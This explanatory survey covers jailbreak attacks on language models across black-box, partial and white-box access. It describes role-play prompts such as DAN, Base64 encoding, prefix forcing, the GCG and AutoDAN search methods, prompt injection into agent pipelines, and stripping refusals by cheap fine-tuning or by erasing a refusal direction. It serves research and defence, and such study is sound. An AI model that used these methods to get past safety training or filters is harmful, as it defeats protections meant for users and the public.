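# Jailbreak attacks on language models: black-box access, white-box access and multi-agent systems

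## What is a jailbreak, and what can the attacker see?

A jailbreak is an input to a language model, or a modification of the model itself, that makes the model produce or do something its safety policy forbids. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and anyone can download some of them for free. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building weapons, and a jailbreak defeats that training or the filters around the model. Security researchers study jailbreaks to learn how reliably models refuse. Other people use them for amusement or to get the forbidden material. The form of an attack depends largely on what the attacker can see. Someone typing into a chat window sees only the model's replies, while someone who has downloaded the model can inspect every number inside it.

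### How a model writes, and how it comes to refuse

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. If x is the prompt and y1, y2, y3 and so on are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

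p(reply | x) = p(y1 | x) × p(y2 | x, y1) × p(y3 | x, y1, y2) × …

Each factor depends on all the preceding tokens, including those the model has just written. The model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other reply, as a sequence of likely tokens, without first checking a list of banned topics.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and the result is a "base model" that continues text. A base model has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Why smart instruction-following makes prompt injection easier* (Thomas, 2025) describes getting a conversation out of one by adding an introduction that made the text read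 like a chat transcript, so that an answer from the bot was the natural continuation. Chat products still work roughly this way. The software joins the operator's rules, the user's question and any attached document into one long text, and the model continues it.

The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, then reward outputs that people (or other models) rate highly and penalise the rest. Safety training is the part of this stage that makes the model likely to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones helpfully. Because it works by shifting probabilities, it doesn't guarantee how the model will respond to requests unlike those in the training data.

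A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, with its weights kept private, as part of a larger system. Bengio and colleagues call GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Three parts of the system around the model matter for jailbreaks. The system prompt is text that the operator places before the conversation to set the model's role and rules. Safety classifiers are separate models or probes that screen the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and can block a reply. Account monitoring lets the provider look for patterns of abuse and close the accounts responsible, since every request passes through its servers under some account.

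### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a jailbreak formally in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey). The attacker starts with a harmful request P that the model M would normally refuse and applies a transformation T to get a new prompt, T(P). The model responds with R = M(T(P)). The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, either a person or another model, decides that R fulfils the intent of P. The judge compares R with P and never sees T(P), because the transformation may have obscured the intent. The attack success rate is the share of successes across many harmful requests, and it depends heavily on the choice of judge and requests.

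That definition covers only prompts, and Xu and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who can retrain the model. Other surveys include them, which makes sense because someone who can get a forbidden answer by altering the model doesn't need a clever prompt.

In January 2024, the delivery firm DPD switched off its customer-service chatbot after customers found that it would swear if they told it to (*The Economist*, quoted in Willison, 2025). This was a harmless jailbreak, in which the customers typed the instructions themselves and got the bot to do something its operator did not want. Jailbreaks that request something dangerous have the same structure.

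Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. In prompt injection, the material a model reads during a task contains instructions that divert it from what its user asked for. Simon Willison, a software developer who popularised the term in September 2022, gives a harmless example in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025). An app asks a model to translate some text into French, but the text tells the model to recite a poem in the style of a pirate instead, and there is a good chance that it will. The poem breaks no safety policy. The attack works because the app has joined trusted instructions and untrusted text into one string, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. The term alludes to SQL injection, an old attack on databases with the same cause.

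Writers still use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. *The Economist* offered the DPD episode as an example of prompt injection, and some researchers list prompt injection as a jailbreaking technique. In their survey of attacks on AI agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) more usefully separate the route by which an attack enters (a user's message, a web page, a stored memory) from its objective. They count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only when it bypasses an explicit safety policy. By that rule, the pirate poem is a prompt injection but not a jailbreak. A web page with hidden text that got a model to write malicious software would be both.

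### From role-play to automated attacks

Chatbot users borrowed the word "jailbreak" from iPhone owners, who used it for removing limits that Apple had built into their phones. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and by the end of the day people had found several ways past its refusals. The blog post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected these methods. The early attacks were written by hand, and many relied on role-play, in which the user asked the model to act as a character who had no rules. The best-known family of these prompts was called DAN, for "do anything now". Users uploaded such prompts to the website JailbreakChat and voted on which ones worked, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025).

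Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, made the first systematic study of jailbreaks shared online. They gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, all posted between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 user accounts. Most users shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Five prompts reached a 95% success rate against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days. These figures need a little care because the test questions varied widely. Models complied most often on political lobbying and legal opinions, two of the 13 forbidden categories. OpenAI was also responding by then. About 71% of the prompts had a success rate below 10% against the version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023, although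 rewording could make the strongest ones work again.

During 2023 researchers began to automate the search for jailbreak prompts. One line of work, starting with an attack called GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), used the internals of an open model to calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely. Another, which includes PAIR, had a second language model write prompts, read the target's replies and revise the prompts. Xu and colleagues find that most attacks still rely partly on hand-made strategies. The literature has grown quickly, and by August 2026 Mia and colleagues had catalogued 116 distinct attacks and 63 defences.

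### Four levels of access

GCG requires access to a model's internals, which researchers call white-box access, while PAIR can work with black-box access, meaning it needs only the model's replies. Two levels of access in between also matter in practice. The table mentions an API (application programming interface), the channel a customer's software uses to send requests to a model.

| Access | What the attacker observes | What the attacker can change | Who has it in practice |
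|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (black-box) | Replies and refusals | The prompt, the conversation, and sometimes documents or pages the model will read | Anyone with a chat account or an API key |
| Token probabilities (partial) | Replies, plus the probabilities of some or all candidate tokens | The same inputs | Customers of an API that returns these numbers |
| Fine-tuning service (partial) | Replies of the retrained model | The weights, indirectly, through uploaded training examples | Customers of a provider that sells retraining, often businesses |
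| Full weights (white-box) | Every weight, internal activation and gradient | Inputs, weights, activations and all surrounding software | Anyone who downloads an open-weight model; the developer's own staff; someone who steals the weights |

Text-only, or black-box, access is the weakest position for an attacker and by far the most common. Xu and colleagues class 28 of the 34 attacks they tabulate as black-box. The label describes the attacker's access to the *target*, so a black-box attacker may still practise on a different model whose weights are public, and may send thousands of prompts, adjusting each one based on the last reply.

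Access varies even within this level. A visitor to a company's chatbot cannot change the system prompt, whereas a developer with an API key can usually write one, which seems to give an attacker some advantage. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on seven open-weight models and changed only the system prompt, using ordinary personality descriptions unrelated to safety. The success rate of one attack on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to as much as 58%, while that of another attack on a newer Llama model fell from 54% to as little as 2%. The same personality also had quite different effects on different models, so control of the system prompt can matter a lot, but its effect is hard to predict.

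Token probabilities give an attacker more information but no new control over the model. Refusals look much the same whether an attempt nearly worked or had no chance, but the probabilities show the difference. Suppose the log probability that a reply opens with a helpful sentence rises from −9 to −6. The visible reply is still a refusal, but the helpful opening has become about twenty times as likely (e³ ≈ 20), so the attacker knows that the last change helped. Papers disagree on what to call this kind of access. Park and colleagues call it grey-box. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, class attacks that use output probabilities as white-box, while Xu and colleagues class several attacks that exploit exposed scores as black-box. Anyone comparing "black-box" results from two papers should check whether the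 attacker saw these probabilities or scores.

A fine-tuning service lets customers change a model's weights without seeing them. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer queries that copy. Legitimate users do this to teach a model a house style or a specialised task. Wu and colleagues treat fine-tuning as the most invasive white-box attack, and cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples significantly weakened a model's safety training. Unlike the effect of a prompt, this damage persists across conversations. The provider of a hosted service can inspect both the training data and the resulting model, whereas a person who retrains a downloaded model avoids this inspection.

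An attacker with the full weights can do all of this and can also compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in any number in the computation would alter the output. The attacker can use gradients to guide the search for a jailbreak, or edit the model directly instead of using prompts. Most of a hosted model's protections are absent, because whoever runs the weights decides whether to add a system prompt or a classifier, and no provider monitors how the model is used. Bengio and colleagues add that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it.

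### The defender's access

Defenders also have an access level, and it is not always higher than the attacker's. Many firms build products on another company's model, as when a shop runs its customer-service bot on a large developer's model through an API. The shop can do little more than write the system prompt and screen customers' messages and the model's replies. Xu and colleagues call a defender with this level of access a black-box defender. A white-box defender can also retrain the model or monitor its internal activations while it runs.

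Xu and colleagues find that retraining is among the most common defences in the literature, but the shop can use it only if its provider offers a fine-tuning service. The shop depends on the provider for anything deeper. With an open-weight model, the shop could retrain and monitor as much as it liked, but an attacker could download the same model and study it at leisure.

### Agents and systems of agents

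An agent is a language model that plans, uses tools or memory, and takes actions over several steps, such as searching the web, editing files or sending email. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that exchange messages or share memory to do a task together.

A simple pipeline has three agents. Suppose a user asks for a report on train travel in Portugal. The *planner* reads the request and divides it into steps. The *worker* carries them out by searching the web, reading pages and writing a draft. The *checker* compares the draft with the request and the rules, then passes it to the user or sends it back. All three may be copies of the same model with different system prompts, and each mostly reads text that another agent wrote.

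In such a pipeline, a malicious user sends a request to the planner and sees only what the checker lets through, which may reveal little about how the planner and the worker behaved. Someone who plants instructions on a web page that the worker will read may see no reply at all, and can only infer success from effects such as an email arriving. Both attackers have less than ordinary black-box access to any single agent, but they have more places to put their text, and every agent that accepts it may pass it to the next.

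## Why do models trained to refuse still comply?

Safety training makes models likely to refuse harmful requests, but a jailbreak can make refusal unlikely. Researchers have looked for the cause in the goals that training rewards, the first words of a model's reply, and the model's internal activity. The best-known work on each dates from 2023 and 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced, so its success rates are out of date. The proposed mechanisms have held up better, though later work has amended all of them. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood.

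### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways in which safety training fails. They called the first "competing objectives". Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict, for example by adding a harmless-looking instruction to begin the reply cheerfully. Ignoring that instruction goes against the model's training, and once the model has written a cheerful opening, a refusal is an unlikely continuation.

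The second failure, "mismatched generalisation", occurs when a model has abilities that its safety training didn't cover. Such gaps arise because pretraining uses far more text, and more varied text, than safety training. The clearest example in the paper was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had probably learned to read Base64 from its pretraining data, but had probably seen no examples of refusing a request written in it.

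Wei and colleagues tried 30 attack methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They included controls to check that the attacks worked for the proposed reasons. When told to begin with an agreeable opening, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of requests, compared with 6% when told to begin with "Hello!" Rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal led to harmful answers on 25% of requests, while the same rules inverted led to none. These gaps amount to five and eight requests out of 32, so they support the explanation but don't measure the effects precisely.

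GPT-4 complied with 34% of harmful requests when they were encoded in Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, mostly failed to understand the encoded requests and gave a harmful answer to 3%, so GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable to this attack. Training a model against one type of attack also did not protect it from others. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role-play, resisted every role-play attack, but at least one other attack succeeded on each of the 32 requests.

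Wei and colleagues therefore argued that making models larger would not solve the problem. The published training objective of InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, rewards good answers but also penalises drifting far from the base model, so some trade-off between safety and plausible text exists at any size. Larger models also have more abilities for safety training to cover. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a request written in it. The study's weakness is that GPT-4 and Claude were closed. Nobody outside the companies could check what the safety training contained, so the study's explanation could be confirmed only indirectly.

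Later work has mostly kept both ideas. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further experimental support for mismatched generalisation. In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied which features of a prompt cause a harmful answer. They combined 100 attack templates with 50 harmful questions, ran the resulting prompts on seven models from 2023 and 2024, and labelled the 35,000 attempts for 37 readable features. They then used an algorithm to infer a causal graph. The features linked directly to harmful answers included giving the model an idealised character, splitting the task into many steps, adding background information, and disguising the text. The first three look like competing objectives and the last like mismatched generalisation.

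The links in the graph may not be causal, because Pan and colleagues inferred them from patterns in the data and prior assumptions about which links were possible, without varying each feature separately. Their main check was to shuffle the data, which reduced the graph from 213 links to 78, but shuffling destroys ordinary correlations as well as causal ones. Four of the five leading causes of harmful answers in the graph are also among the five leading causes of refusals.

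### Shallow safety training

A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training can make a harmful reply h to a request x improbable by changing only the first one:

p(h | x) = p(first token | x) × p(rest of h | x, first token)

The probability of a harmful response is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If the first probability is close to zero, the product is too, even if the second is close to one. The model then seems safe until something gets it past the first token. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called this "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and found it in the open models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B.

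Researchers compared each chat model with its base model, token by token, on harmful replies, using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The two models differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. A second test showed that a few opening words can make a model look safe. The Llama base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of 330 requests. When the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2%, because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

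The Llama chat model produced harmful content in 42% of cases when it was given the first five tokens of a harmful reply, and in 57% when it was given the first 40. Retraining a chat model on harmful examples changed the first few tokens of its replies most, and six training steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 88%.

Qi and colleagues trace the shallowness to the training data. People who write example answers don't start a harmful reply and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever generates a harmful continuation that could be penalised.

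If this account is right, deeper training should help. Qi and colleagues tested this by training the Llama model further on examples in which a harmful reply breaks off and turns into a refusal. When an attacker supplied the first five tokens of a harmful reply, the success rate fell from 42% to 3%, and the model remained almost as useful. The training helped less against GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string to add to a prompt. GCG's success rate on the same requests fell from 37% to 18%. Further training on harmful examples could also still undo the protection. Shallowness therefore explains much of the weakness in these models, but not all of it.

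*ShallowDefend* (2026) accepts that alignment is shallow but questions the remedy. In its design, the safety decision still comes early, in a written assessment that the model completes before replying instead of in a fragile opening phrase. Training affects the whole assessment, most strongly near the decision.

### The refusal direction

While a model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, which its layers update in turn. Such a list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and directions in that space often correspond to concepts. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that corresponds to refusal. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through a model, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted:

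r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

In each of 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, researchers found a direction in the activations that could switch refusal off or on. Erasing it made the models answer harmful requests that they had almost always refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. The erasure hardly affected other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points. An attacker who has the weights can make the erasure permanent.

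The direction may also help explain attacks that only change the prompt. In one small model, an optimised GCG-type string cut the refusal signal to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length did not. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that this result comes from a single string on a single model, and that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

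Even in the original results, a single direction did not fully account for refusal. With that direction erased, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% of test requests without its default system prompt, but only 23% with it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controlled refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including dangerous requests, unanswerably vague ones and requests beyond a model's abilities. The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in almost the same proportion, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style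 of the refusal. With the safety direction erased, the models still declined 30% to 50% of the vague or impossible requests. Adjusting a single direction seems to be a good way to control whether a model refuses, but the underlying mechanism seems more complicated.

A model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues found in 2025, as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), that models represent harm and refusal along different directions. Under some jailbreaks, the refusal disappeared but the internal sign of harm remained.

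### Models that reason before they answer

Those studies used chat models that answer immediately. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, so there are more points at which they can settle on refusing or complying. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four open models write several chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then several answers for each chain. Answers that shared a chain agreed much more often on whether to refuse than answers that shared only the prompt, so the chain itself affected the outcome.

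In one model that had learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning, small changes to the wording of the first sentence of its reasoning could determine whether it complied. On one prompt, one version of that sentence led to compliance almost every time and another led to refusal every time, which looks like shallow alignment moved to the start of the chain of thought. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome was determined more gradually. The two models differ in both size and training, so it is unclear from this comparison which matters. Erasing a refusal direction still increased harmful answers in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and it typically lowered their scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

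Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effects of activations and written reasoning on refusal in a model with 8 billion parameters. They took 100 harmful requests that the model always refused and pushed its activations away from refusal. With the original chain of thought held fixed, the model complied with 39% of the requests. Removing the chain raised this to 70%, which suggests that the original reasoning had helped sustain the refusal. Letting the model write a new chain under the same push raised compliance to 94%. When the researchers kept the new chain but stopped the push, compliance was 48%. Refusal in this model thus depends on both its activations and its written reasoning. Yang and colleagues did not test which parts of the reasoning matter, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found that, on some prompts, the first sentence could determine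 whether the same model complied.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) finds that long reasoning can dilute the refusal signal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) finds that this signal drops sharply in the last few tokens before the answer in models that do badly on safety tests, but drops little or not at all in better-aligned models. The weakness therefore seems to depend on how developers train a model and not to be inevitable in models that reason.

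### A theoretical limit on training

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether training could ever remove the problem. People often summarise their answer as "any behaviour with non-zero probability can be elicited by some prompt". The theorem itself needs more than that. It treats the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

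P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 to +1, and the bad component's average score must stay at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. The two components must also stay distinguishable, with an average KL divergence above β for each new sentence, however long the text becomes. Under these conditions some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε, and its length in sentences need be no more than about

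(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

The reasoning resembles updating on evidence. Each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies that component's odds by roughly e^β, so enough of them overcome any starting odds. With α at one in a billion, β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives about five sentences. Making the bad component a billion times rarer raises that only to nine, so within this model of the problem, training that reduces a behaviour without eliminating it gives little protection.

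The experiments fitted the theory reasonably well. The chat version of Llama 2 13B began to behave badly after a few sentences of suitable text, close to the predicted length. But the behaviours were general attitudes, such as being disagreeable, and a copy of the model fine-tuned to misbehave had to stand in for the bad component. The score also covers only the next sentence, so the results don't show that such text could produce a long, accurate answer to a dangerous technical question.

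The theorem also doesn't settle how hard it is to find a jailbreak. It limits the length of a prompt that works, not the number of attempts needed to find one. The proof samples the prompt from the bad component, which a real attacker cannot isolate. The theorem concerns a model with fixed weights on its own, without classifiers that block replies or providers that close accounts. A model that satisfies every assumption could take minutes or months to break. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) addresses a different limit, the best result that any training method could achieve with a given base model and measure of good answers.

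### Which account predicts which weakness

If competing objectives explain jailbreaks, attacks should work when they make refusal conflict with other learned behaviour, such as staying in character or following style rules, and larger models should remain vulnerable to them. If the cause is mismatched generalisation, attacks should work through rare languages, encodings and formats, with new gaps opening as models learn new skills and closing as safety training covers them. If safety training is shallow, models are vulnerable to anything that controls or changes the start of a reply, including repeated sampling and a little retraining. The refusal direction matters most for open-weight models, because their users can edit activations directly. Wolf and colleagues' theorem predicts that long adversarial contexts will remain a problem but does not identify which ones.

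Many attacks fit several of these explanations at once. GCG usually searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, which exploits shallow training. After that opening, continuing plausibly conflicts with refusing, as in competing objectives. In the one case that Arditi and colleagues examined, the string also suppressed the refusal direction. These explanations describe the same event at different levels, so evidence for one is not evidence against another.

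Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation imply different strengths for a model's internal sign of harm. The sign should be weak if a disguised request succeeds because safety training never covered the disguise, but it should still be there if a role-play succeeds because following instructions outweighed refusing. Zhao and colleagues' separation of harm from refusal gives researchers a way to check this, at least in models whose activations they can read.

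## How do white-box attacks use a model's internals?

An attacker who has downloaded a model can use gradients to guide the search for a prompt, use the model's own probabilities to score candidate prompts, or change the activations or weights to remove refusal without any special prompt. The first two methods leave the model unchanged and produce text that the attacker can try on other requests and other models, while changing the weights produces a different model.

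### Making a compliant opening more likely

The best-known gradient attack is GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. To find a string that makes the model likely to begin by agreeing, the attack tries to minimise a "loss":

loss = −ln p(compliant opening | request + added string)

The loss falls as the opening becomes more probable. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the loss with one term for each token of the opening, because the logarithm of a product is a sum.

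Suppose the target phrase is "the kettle boiled", and the model gives its three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it. The probability of the phrase is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the loss is −ln 0.36, or about 1.02. The first token contributes 0.69, the second 0.22 and the third 0.11. If a change to the prompt raised the first probability to 0.9, the phrase's probability would rise to 0.65 and the loss would fall to 0.43. Raising the probability of the least likely token can therefore reduce the loss the most. In a model with shallow safety training, the least likely token is usually the first token of a compliant reply.

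Zou and colleagues targeted the opening of a reply instead of a complete harmful answer, because a fixed answer would suit only one request and rule out all other ways of answering it. A single agreeable word would be too loose a target, because a string that changed the subject and asked for a joke would also make that word likely. They settled on a phrase that agrees and refers to the request. The attack relies on the model's tendency to continue as it has begun, but the loss doesn't measure the rest of the reply, so it can be low even when the answer is useless.

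### Why the search is expensive

Researchers had been attacking image classifiers with gradients for about ten years before GCG. The method suits images because each pixel can change by a tiny amount, and a gradient predicts the effect of tiny changes well. A few steps in the direction the gradient indicates often fool the classifier.

Because text is discrete, an attacker can't change a token slightly, only replace it with another. The gradient gives only a rough estimate of a replacement's effect, so the attacker has to check these estimates by running the model repeatedly. Testing every possible string is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens.

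Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, estimate that GCG takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image models. They allowed the attacker 513,000 evaluations spread over two models, the same number as in the original work. Because each attack takes so long to find, it is much less practical to defend language models by training them on a constant supply of fresh attacks, which is one of the strongest defences for image models.

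Before GCG, automatic searches had mostly failed against chat models with safety training. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three earlier methods on two open models, running a separate search for each of 100 harmful requests. GCG succeeded on 99% of the requests with Vicuna-7B and 56% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Two of the earlier methods reached at most 11% on Vicuna and 0% on Llama. The third, AutoPrompt, reached 95% on Vicuna and 45% on Llama.

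More worryingly, a single string optimised on 25 requests at once also worked on 100 requests not used in the search, succeeding 98% of the time with Vicuna and 84% with Llama. An attacker could therefore run the search once and reuse the string. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out a request as a success, so these figures don't measure how accurate or useful the answers were.

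### Why attackers wanted readable prompts

GCG strings usually look like gibberish, which makes them easy to detect. A filter can measure a prompt's perplexity, which is low for fluent text and high for improbable text. It uses the same probabilities as the GCG loss, but averages them over the tokens of the prompt:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p(token | preceding tokens))

The kettle phrase would score about 1.4. Ordinary prompts score higher than that, and GCG strings often score in the hundreds or thousands.

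Jain and colleagues tested perplexity filters with five open models, and at most 1% of GCG prompts got through on any model. They also modified the attack to keep perplexity low, but as they gave this goal more weight, the attack's success rate soon fell below that of the plain harmful requests. However, the filters also flagged between 6% and 9% of harmless prompts on average, depending on the version, which Jain and colleagues considered too many for a filter that rejects whatever it flags.

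A readable prompt would avoid this problem. People had been writing readable jailbreaks by hand since 2022, but the work was slow. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) automated it with a genetic algorithm, which searches by producing variations on its best candidates. It started from handwritten prompts and scored each variation by the probability that the model would begin its reply by complying. GCG uses the same score, but AutoDAN requires less access because it needs only the probability and not the gradient.

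On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the handwritten starting prompt succeeded 2% of the time, GCG 45% and AutoDAN 61%. A perplexity filter reduced GCG's rate to zero on this model and left AutoDAN's unchanged. On Vicuna, the filter reduced GCG's rate from 97% to 39%. AutoDAN took about 12 minutes per prompt, compared with 15 for GCG on the same hardware. Liu and colleagues ran the Llama tests without a system prompt and acknowledge that AutoDAN does poorly when Llama 2 has a robust one.

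In the same month, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also used the name *AutoDAN* for a different method, which does use gradients. It writes a prompt from left to right, choosing each token both for its effect on the target model and for how naturally it follows the text so far. These goals conflict more when few words would sound natural. Many words can follow "she walked to the", so the search has some freedom, but hardly anything except "time" can follow "once upon a".

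Zhu and colleagues gave their method no examples of human jailbreaks, yet its prompts often used strategies familiar from handwritten ones. They also appeared to exploit both competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. This gives Wei and colleagues' account some independent support, because the search arrived at those weaknesses without being told about them. (A third method, AutoDAN-Turbo, needs only the target's outputs and is not a white-box attack at all.)

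### Gradient attacks on newer models

GCG has had many successors. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists versions that search faster, such as Faster GCG and Momentum-GCG, and others, such as AmpleGCG, that aim to work better on models the attacker cannot inspect. Some methods changed the objective, such as DSN, which makes agreement more likely and refusals less likely, according to Wu and colleagues.

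Tan and colleagues also ran GCG on three newer open models and measured success in two ways. Under the older measure, a reply counts as a success if it contains none of the usual refusal phrases. Under the stricter one, GPT-4o judges whether the reply is harmful.

| Model | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o | Harmful, on coding requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 66.1% |
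| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not used | 4.0% | 12.3% |

The gap between the first two columns of figures casts doubt on many early results that relied on refusal phrases, including the AutoDAN rates above, although Liu and colleagues also had a language model recheck their replies and the two measures mostly agreed. Tan and colleagues designed a variant of GCG that got closer to the target opening without producing more harmful answers. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the success rate measured by refusal phrases to 73.6%, but the rate according to GPT-4o hardly changed.

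Tan and colleagues attribute the low rate on GPT-OSS-20B to its size, arguing that larger models are harder to optimise against, but three models are too few to establish this. GPT-OSS-20B also had different safety training, and it settles on refusing or complying only gradually as it reasons, so an attack on the opening words may have less effect. The search budget was also smaller than in the original experiments, which probably lowered all the rates.

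*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports that the latest models have better defences against GCG strings, but this doesn't make them safe from other attacks. Mia and colleagues tried nine attacks on two recent small models, and they warn against assuming that a model resists jailbreaks because it refuses plain harmful requests.

### Removing refusal from the weights

Jain and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an attacker who holds the weights could skip the search for a prompt, remove the safety training by fine-tuning the model on examples of compliance, and then ask directly. This takes far fewer resources than building a model because the model already has the knowledge and skills, and only its tendency to refuse has to change.

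Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned what was the most capable open-weight model at its release. The work took one graphics processor (GPU) and cost less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, and the fine-tuned model refused 5. The fine-tuned model also largely stopped refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, although the training examples included no such requests, which suggests that the fine-tuning had weakened refusal in general. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.62 before fine-tuning and 0.63 after.

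By July 2024 the price had fallen much further. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, reported removing refusal from Llama 3 8B in five minutes for under $0.50, and from the 70B version in 45 minutes for under $2.50. These sums are not quite comparable with the earlier $200, which included generating the training examples, because Volkov reused existing examples and counted only computing time. Volkov also examined the method of Arditi and colleagues, which edits out the refusal direction without training. All the methods had little effect on scores in standard multiple-choice tests.

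Most users of an altered model don't have to alter it themselves, because someone can publish the altered weights, or a small add-on file for the original ones, for others to download. According to Volkov, a good version of Llama 3 70B without refusals was publicly available 20 days after the model's release.

The evidence about the quality of a model's answers is weaker than the evidence about whether it refuses. Multiple-choice scores show that a model has kept its general knowledge, but not that it gives competent answers to the requests it used to refuse. Volkov noted that the attack success rate counts any attempt to answer as a success, even a poor one, and judged the quality of the harmful replies only by eye.

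*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a more thorough test that OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, in August 2025. The company's researchers trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on a hard science test. Tan and colleagues' optimised prompts had a success rate of only 4% on the smaller model. The two studies used different models and different tests, but they suggest that safety training can hold up well against an optimised prompt and still give little protection against further training.

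### Are white-box attacks always stronger?

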